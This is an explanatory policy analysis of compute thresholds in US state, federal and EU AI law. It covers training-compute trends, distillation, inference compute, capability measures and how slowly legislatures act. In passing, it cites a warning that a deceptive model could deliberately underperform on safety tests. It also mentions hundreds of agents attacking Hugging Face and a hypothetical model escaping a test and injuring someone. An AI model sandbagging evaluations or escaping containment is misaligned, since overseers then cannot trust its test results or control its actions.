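The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published how much compute they used for training. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then a year old, as the largest known training run. Epoch estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year, which would imply a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by mid-2026. Either the largest runs have stopped growing at that rate or developers have kept the bigger ones secret. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train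 an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will reach even 10^27 by June 2027.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity that five leading developers use. These estimates can show that a company was able to train a model above the threshold, but not whether it did. The laws still work without published training figures, because each developer can calculate how much computation it used. But secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to notice when a company fails to report a model it should have.

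### Better algorithms

Suppose a developer in late 2023 needed 10^26 operations to give a model a certain level of ability. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer in late 2026 needs 27 times fewer:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 4 × 10^24 operations

At a sixfold yearly improvement, the requirement falls by a factor of 216:

10^26 ÷ 6^3 ≈ 5 × 10^23 operations

The first figure is less than half of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. The second is less than Meta used for the smallest Llama 3 model of 2024, with 8 billion parameters. Whether matching the 2023 model takes a major company or a modestly funded laboratory therefore depends on which rate is used.

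Nobody knows precisely how fast training algorithms are improving. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. After three years, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations at the slow end of the range and about 7 × 10^23 at the fast end. The paper measures how well models predict text, so the rate for a dangerous skill, such as planning a cyberattack, could be quite different.

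Hooker gives examples of small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scores well above Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best score for models with under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Comparing parameter counts somewhat exaggerates the savings in compute, because Meta trained its small model on far more text. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters as the small Llama, but by the usual formula its training took about five times as many operations (3.8 × 10^24 compared with 7.2 × 10^23).

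Lawmakers could lower the threshold as training methods improve. In Heim and Koessler's view, it should fall no faster than the methods improve, because society may also get better at defending itself against models of a given ability. A lower threshold would also cover many more developers. By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 models above 10^25 operations and at least 324 that were probably above 10^23.

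Cheaper chips are a reason to raise the threshold instead. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million in 2024, assuming what they call an optimistic rental price. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million, or about $98 million for each 10^26 operations. The amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually covers developers with smaller budgets. The 10^26 threshold can therefore become both too high to catch every dangerous model and too low to spare small firms. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so they could address only the second problem.

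### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, partly because the later phases used little compute. Reinforcement learning, one of those phases, can now use enough to matter. A company that spent 90 days on it with 100,000 H100 chips would perform about 7.8 × 10^25 operations, more than three-quarters of the threshold. This assumes that each chip delivers 10^14 useful operations per second, a quarter of the speed Meta reported for pre-training, because the model must generate many trial answers, which uses the chips inefficiently.

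SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count reinforcement learning toward the threshold, so a developer can't get under it by moving work out of pre-training. But an operation in one phase can improve a model much more than one in another. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the extra training to teach a model to benefit from longer reasoning can need very little data and computation. A small addition to the total can therefore greatly change what the model can do.

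OpenAI's recent models suggest that the amount of pre-training has become a worse guide to a model's ability. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. The article also reports that earlier GPT releases were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. GPT-5 did not continue that trend, which would have required 10^27 operations of pre-training.

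### Computation when a model answers

Developers and users can also improve results after training, at the stage called inference, by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. At about two operations per active parameter, a model with 50 billion active parameters uses 10^11 operations per token. If it makes 1,000 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, it performs 10^18 operations. That is only a hundred-millionth of the 10^26 threshold, but a thousand attempts can solve problems that a single attempt usually does not. The method works best on tasks where success is easy to recognise, including harmful ones such as breaking into a computer.

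*Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing compute thresholds and finds none that attaches a duty to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* would include inference in any measure of a model's performance, since developers can partly substitute it for training. Inference would be hard to write into a threshold, because the amount of compute depends on each user and nobody knows it before release. A law could more easily require developers to test a model with ample inference compute. Heim and Koessler similarly recommend that evaluators try to bring out a model's full abilities with whatever enhancements are available.

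They also argue that such enhancements often work better on larger models, so the models with the most training would usually stay ahead. This supports using compute to find the most capable models, but it doesn't show that smaller ones are safe, and it has little bearing on groups of models. Hooker points out that the policies don't specify whether the threshold applies to one model or to a system of interacting agents, such as the hundreds that attacked Hugging Face.

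### Distillation

Distillation can take very little computation. Suppose a "teacher" model with 100 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of training text, and a "student" model with 10 billion parameters learns from it. Writing the text takes about 2 × 10^23 operations, and training the student takes about 6 × 10^22. The total is about a quarter of one percent of the threshold, even if the teacher took more than 10^26 operations to train.

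An explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act says that the total should include the computation used to generate synthetic data. In this example, that would add the computation used to write the training text to that used to train the student, but the total would still be far below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The first version of New York's legislation went further by covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million. But at Grok 4's cost per operation, this student and its training text would cost only about $250,000. To cover students of frontier models, a law would need a much lower cost threshold or no cost threshold at all.

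The threshold is still useful despite distillation, because someone has to train a capable teacher model first. If the teacher is above the threshold and its developer is subject to US law, the developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. Officials could learn from the report which abilities will soon appear in smaller models, but it wouldn't require the developers of those models to do anything.

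### The dispute over compute thresholds

Both sides agree that compute is a poor measure of danger. Hooker points out that a compute threshold treats two models trained with equal compute identically, even if only one has had safety training. She also argues that researchers are bad at predicting specific abilities from scale, so no government can know where risk begins to rise. Cohere, the AI developer whose research arm Hooker led at the time, makes similar points in its policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds*.

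Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. They want a threshold to serve only as a first filter. Other regulators use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, starts its ecological risk assessments by checking whether contaminants exceed a certain concentration, and investigates thoroughly only if they do. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. By that rule, 10^26 is a reasonable threshold for reporting and testing. The Sanders–Casar bill, which would pause all training above 10^25 operations, relies on a compute threshold far more heavily than defenders of such thresholds recommend.

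Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the best language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers should appear in them first. That argument was stronger when GPT-4 led the field than after GPT-4.5. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that pre-training might become less important, but they expected any such change to be gradual. GPT-5 arrived about 15 months after their paper, and Hooker's warning that the relationship between compute and risk was changing rapidly now looks more accurate than their forecast. But she didn't show that another measure could serve the same purpose before training begins.

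Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that a threshold rewards developers for finding ways to use less compute. This is true, but the extra reward is probably small. Halving the cost of a run like Grok 4's would save a company $245 million, while the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The incentive could matter more for a run just above 10^26, where a small cut in compute would remove the duties.

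The number of covered models may also become a problem. In 2025, Epoch forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and 235 by the start of 2030 (61 to 528). These figures count new training runs for publicly known models, not every later version. A few companies would probably train many of them, so the number of developers would grow more slowly. Even so, a new office like New York's would struggle to examine dozens of risk assessments a year.

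Removing the 10^26 threshold from legislation might not end its influence. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that courts and regulators could treat training compute as a sign of risk under existing law, even if no statute set a threshold.

### Other ways to choose who is covered

Legislators and researchers have used or proposed several other criteria, sometimes together with compute.

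| Criterion | Where it appears | What it repairs | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | The three state laws, for heavier duties | Spares small firms as computing gets cheaper | Misses rich laboratories with no product |
| Development spending | FRONTIER Act, together with revenue | Reaches well-funded developers with modest sales | Misses efficient developers and invites disputes over accounting |
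| Training cost | SB 1047 and New York's first text, together with compute | Drops training runs that many firms can afford | Exempts more powerful models as prices fall |
| Measured capability | The June 2026 federal order | Catches capable models however developers made them | Needs a working model and reliable tests |
| Position relative to other models | Hooker's proposal | Moves with the field without a vote | Tracks rank rather than danger |

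The two financial tests on developers mostly determine how heavy their duties are, and a training cost test combined with a compute test can only narrow coverage. So none of the three extends coverage to a model below the 10^26 threshold.

Measuring capability addresses all four causes of ageing most directly. If a small distilled model can help someone attack a power station, a good test will show it. But test results can change with the wording of a prompt, and proving that a model lacks an ability is difficult. Heim and Koessler warn that a developer could choose favourable tests, or that a deceptive model could deliberately underperform. They also considered "effective compute", which adjusts the operations count for better algorithms. A run of 2 × 10^25 operations with methods five times as efficient as the reference would count as 10^26. They advise regulators against using it for now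 because the result depends on which test is used to measure efficiency, and checking it could require access to a company's trade secrets.

A relative threshold would avoid setting a permanent number. Hooker proposes one that adjusts automatically to cover a certain percentile of each year's models, and that uses an index of several measures instead of compute alone. But a developer starting a training run might not know whether its model will be covered, because that would depend on what competitors release. A dangerous model could also stop being covered just because others had overtaken it.

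The EU's AI Act combines a numerical threshold with official judgement. A developer whose model crosses the threshold can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent, and can amend the threshold without a new law. This allows officials to correct for models the threshold wrongly includes or misses, but it gives them more discretion and developers less certainty. No US state law on frontier models gives an agency a comparable power to cover a dangerous small model.

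Another approach is to regulate the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, with spending on AI research and development as one possible test for which companies to cover. Duties would apply to everything a large developer does, including its experiments, its distilled models and the way it runs groups of agents. The drawbacks are that a small firm could adapt a powerful open-weight model without being covered, and a large company might have to document harmless projects.

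Company-based duties would close one gap that the revenue tests leave open. SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents only when they involve a frontier model. If a distilled model below 10^26 operations escaped from a large developer's test and injured someone, the developer might not have to report it, even though the law covers the company. Legislators could keep the compute threshold to identify which companies are covered, then require those companies to report serious incidents involving any of their models.

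## How long each law took, set against technical progress

Under most laws that use the 10^26 threshold, only the legislature can change it, and legislatures have been slow to pass these laws in the first place. The table gives the dates of the main attempts. Each lag runs from the first proposal to the first day a company had a legal duty, in months of 30.4 days. For pending bills, the count stops at December 4, 2026.

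| Measure | Proposed | Passed | Signed or issued | First duty | Later change | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting order | – | Not needed | October 30, 2023 | January 26, 2024 | Revoked January 20, 2025 | 2.9 |
| Commerce's quarterly reporting rule | September 11, 2024 | Not needed | Never | Never | Never finished | – |
| AI Diffusion Rule (chips and closed weights) | – | Not needed | January 2025 | Due May 15, 2025 | Dropped May 13, 2025; repealed November 2026 | – |
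| Rule on rented chips abroad | – | Not needed | November 16, 2026 | November 19, 2026 | None | 0.1 |
| California SB 1047 | February 7, 2024 | August 2024 | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | Never | SB 53 followed | – |
| California SB 53 | January 7, 2025 | September 2025 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | None | 11.8 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | June 2025 | December 19, 2025 | January 1, 2027 | Rewritten March 27, 2026 | 22 |
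| Illinois SB 315 | – | 2026 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | None | 5.9 from signature |
| Utah HB 286 | Early 2026 | No | No | Never | Died in the Senate | – |
| Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework | September 2023 | No | No | Never | Never became a bill | – |
| S. 2938 (federal testing) | September 29, 2025 | No | No | None yet | None | 14.2 so far |
| FRONTIER Act | July 23, 2026 | No | No | None yet | Revision outlined November 19 | 4.4 so far |
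| AI Kill Switch Act | July 23, 2026 | No | No | None yet | None | 4.4 so far |
| Sanders–Casar ban | September 23, 2026 | No | No | None yet | None | 2.4 so far |

Agencies acting for a president were by far the fastest. SB 53 was the only statute in the table that already bound developers. Congress first heard the case for licensing in May 2023, and three and a half years later it had imposed no duty on anyone for training a frontier model.

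The measured lag depends heavily on where the count starts. If California's count begins with SB 1047, its lag almost doubles to 22.8 months, slightly longer than New York's. The Illinois count begins at signature, so the state's full lag is longer than the table shows.

### Three measures of technical progress

Training compute, the measure closest to the one in the laws, grows four- to fivefold a year, according to estimates by Heim and Koessler and by Epoch AI. The supply of computing capacity seems to be growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates from chip sales that it rose 2.6-fold over a year. If that continues, developers can keep increasing training compute at the same rate only by using a larger share of the chips or training for longer.

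The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures results instead. It combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it refits all the scores as new results come in, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. Epoch reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. An earlier Epoch analysis found that growth sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

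The best of Epoch's scores was 126 both when Biden signed his order and when Commerce sent out its survey. It rose from 143 to 155 between the introduction of SB 53 and the day the law took effect. Between the introduction of the RAISE Act and June 2026, more than six months before that law takes effect, it rose from 143 to 162. These differences are approximate, because the 90 percent interval for the 162 score runs from 159 to 166.

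The third measure is the "50 percent time horizon", which METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face breach, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human times. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model can work alone, and most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

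The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent data point to a faster rate. A chart by Poleg gives METR's fitted doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, or a little over four months.

The newest values are the least certain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set METR used until this autumn. That set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

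In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress is still exponential on some tasks, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

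### What 22 months amounts to

New York's lag of 22 months contains five and a half periods of four months. If horizons double in each period, they grow by a factor of:

2^(22 ÷ 4) = 2^5.5 ≈ 45

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. At the older rate of seven months, the same lag gives a factor of about 9.

| Measure and assumed pace | Over 12 months (SB 53) | Over 22 months (RAISE Act) |
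|---|---|---|
| Training compute, four- to fivefold a year | 4 to 5 times | 13 to 19 times |
| ECI, 14 points a year | 14 points | 26 points |
| Time horizon, doubling every seven months | 3.3 times | 9 times |
| Time horizon, doubling every four months | 8 times | 45 times |

OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of about 40 minutes on programming tasks, so a 45-fold rise would bring it to 30 hours. That wouldn't make a model 45 times as dangerous, because the danger depends on particular skills, who can use the model and how well its possible targets are defended. Someone trying to make a biological weapon, for example, needs laboratory knowledge that METR's tasks hardly test. The horizon can also understate a danger, because it describes one agent on one task, while hundreds of agents took part in the July attack.

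The tasks are also tidier than real work. METR (2026) notes that none of them involves going back and forth with a person, so a three-year horizon wouldn't show whether a model could replace someone on a three-year project. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the chart badly overstates what models can do inside companies. He draws partly on OpenAI, which estimated in an update to its September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That implies a horizon of under four hours on OpenAI's real research, far below METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from eight months earlier. But the agents' success rate on this real work still doubled in seven months.

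Technical progress may also be speeding up. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and found that benchmark scores for its models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If so, a compute threshold wouldn't register the change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the finding properly.

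### Where the time goes

Legislative debate accounted for little of the lag in New York's RAISE Act. The legislature passed the bill about three months after its introduction, but the first duty takes effect almost 19 months after that vote. The governor took six of those months to negotiate and sign the bill, and legislators took another three to pass the changes she wanted. The negotiated version also delayed the start date by more than nine months.

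The veto in California delayed legislation by a full year. A bill that fails usually has to wait for the next legislative session. Most states work in two-year cycles, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, and Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold a regular session only every other year.

Legislators also choose late start dates. Illinois's audit duty begins 18 months after the governor signed the law, and California's ban on unregistered AI auditors begins almost 28 months after Governor Newsom signed it into law. Some delay is useful. In New York, for example, an earlier deadline would have made companies file with an office that barely existed.

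Rulemaking can be the slowest step. Commerce's reporting rule, for example, is still unfinished. An order or statute that depends on later rules is therefore delayed a second time, and a change of government can mean those rules are never finished.

### Bills in the states and in Congress

State legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 bills and 99 new laws in 2024, then 1,208 bills and 144 new laws in 2025, when roughly one bill in eight became law. Other trackers define an AI bill differently. CCIA found 1,134 bills in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast, while Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked only 210 that could affect private companies' AI work, 20 of which passed.

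States enacted AI laws at nearly the same pace in 2026 as in 2025, despite federal pressure. According to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026), they had enacted 109 by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. But only 29 states had passed any, down from 39, and many of the new laws concerned chatbots, children and consumer protection. Very few state AI laws deal with frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois have full laws on them, and Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections.

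Congress has enacted no law on frontier training. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of bills up to mid-June, shows one enacted law. That law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, deals with sexual images published without consent.

Comparing thousands of state bills with one federal law exaggerates the difference, because 50 legislatures produce more bills than one and most of those bills have nothing to do with training runs. Three states have laws on frontier models and the federal government has none, but those three laws may still reach most of the industry. OpenAI called the Illinois bill a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set the standard for everyone, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

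### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado shows the problems an early law can bring, although its law covered automated decisions in areas such as jobs and housing, not training runs. Governor Jared Polis signed the law, the first of its kind, in May 2024 despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). It would have required companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems and run programmes to manage the risks, starting in February 2026.

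Colorado legislators tried to amend the law in 2025 but only postponed it to June 30, 2026. xAI sued, and the Justice Department intervened on its side. A federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. No court had decided whether the law was valid. Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1, and Governor Polis signed it on May 14.

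The new law drops the impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people about automated tools that materially influence important decisions, explain unfavourable results, and allow corrections and human review (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the state must now write detailed rules, which the old law had left optional. The duties start on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

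In Colorado, more than 31 months will therefore pass between the signing of the first law and the first duty taking effect. That is longer than either California or New York took to get from a proposal to a duty in effect. Companies prepared for two years for requirements that never applied, and the people the law was meant to protect did not benefit from it.

It is less certain that haste was to blame. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation between consumer advocates and companies worried about costs. EPIC, which favours strict rules, objected that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). On that view, the long wait gave opponents time to dismantle a sound law. Both explanations are probably partly right. The governor had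 doubts from the start, and the lawsuit made it much harder for the legislature to leave the law unchanged. With more time, legislators might have settled the disagreement before passing the bill, or they might never have passed it.

### Whether law can keep pace

The federal government has acted within days or weeks when it already had the power, so the claim that law can't keep up with AI is too broad. BIS's November rule bound chip suppliers three days after it was released. Biden's survey reached developers before any model had beaten GPT-4's score on Epoch's index. But a new president undid both the Diffusion Rule and the order behind the survey within four months of taking office.

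Statutes can also stay current if they describe outcomes rather than techniques. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risk, whatever testing methods they use, so the duty applies to groups of AI agents as well as to chatbots. But an outcome such as an injury may come too late to serve as a warning, as the July breach showed.

Incident reports are supposed to keep regulators informed between votes, but the public learned nothing from them in SB 53's first year. Independent researchers don't reliably provide this information either. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that companies decide whether groups like METR get access.

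Staffing is a more ordinary and possibly more serious problem. Keith reports that Alan Butler, at the panel in Washington on December 1, questioned whether existing federal agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI. An agency with up-to-date powers can still have too few specialists to understand the reports it receives.

### Passing a law and revising one

Much of the argument about speed concerns a law's first passage, but a legislature may need to revise the law many times afterward. Revision can be quick when the main parties agree. New York replaced the whole RAISE Act in under three months because the governor and legislators had already settled the terms, and Colorado revised its law in 13 days under pressure from a court order.

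Without such an agreement, revision can take longer than the original law did. OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, 2026 exposed the gap in SB 53. If California's legislature fixes it in the 2027 session on the normal timetable, the change will take effect on January 1, 2028, more than 17 months after the disclosure. SB 53 itself took less than 12. (A two-thirds vote in both chambers could make the change effective immediately.)

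Suppose a legal definition fits the technology for 24 months and then takes 17 months to revise. It would fit for 24 of every 41 months, or 59 percent of the time. If an agency could revise it in six months, the share would rise to 80 percent. Passing the first version sooner would not change either figure. The FRONTIER Act would speed up changes to safety frameworks in this way, but only Congress could lower the compute threshold. An agency with the power to move the threshold in both directions could lower it without waiting for Congress, but an administration hostile to regulation could use the same power to raise the threshold until the law covered almost nobody.
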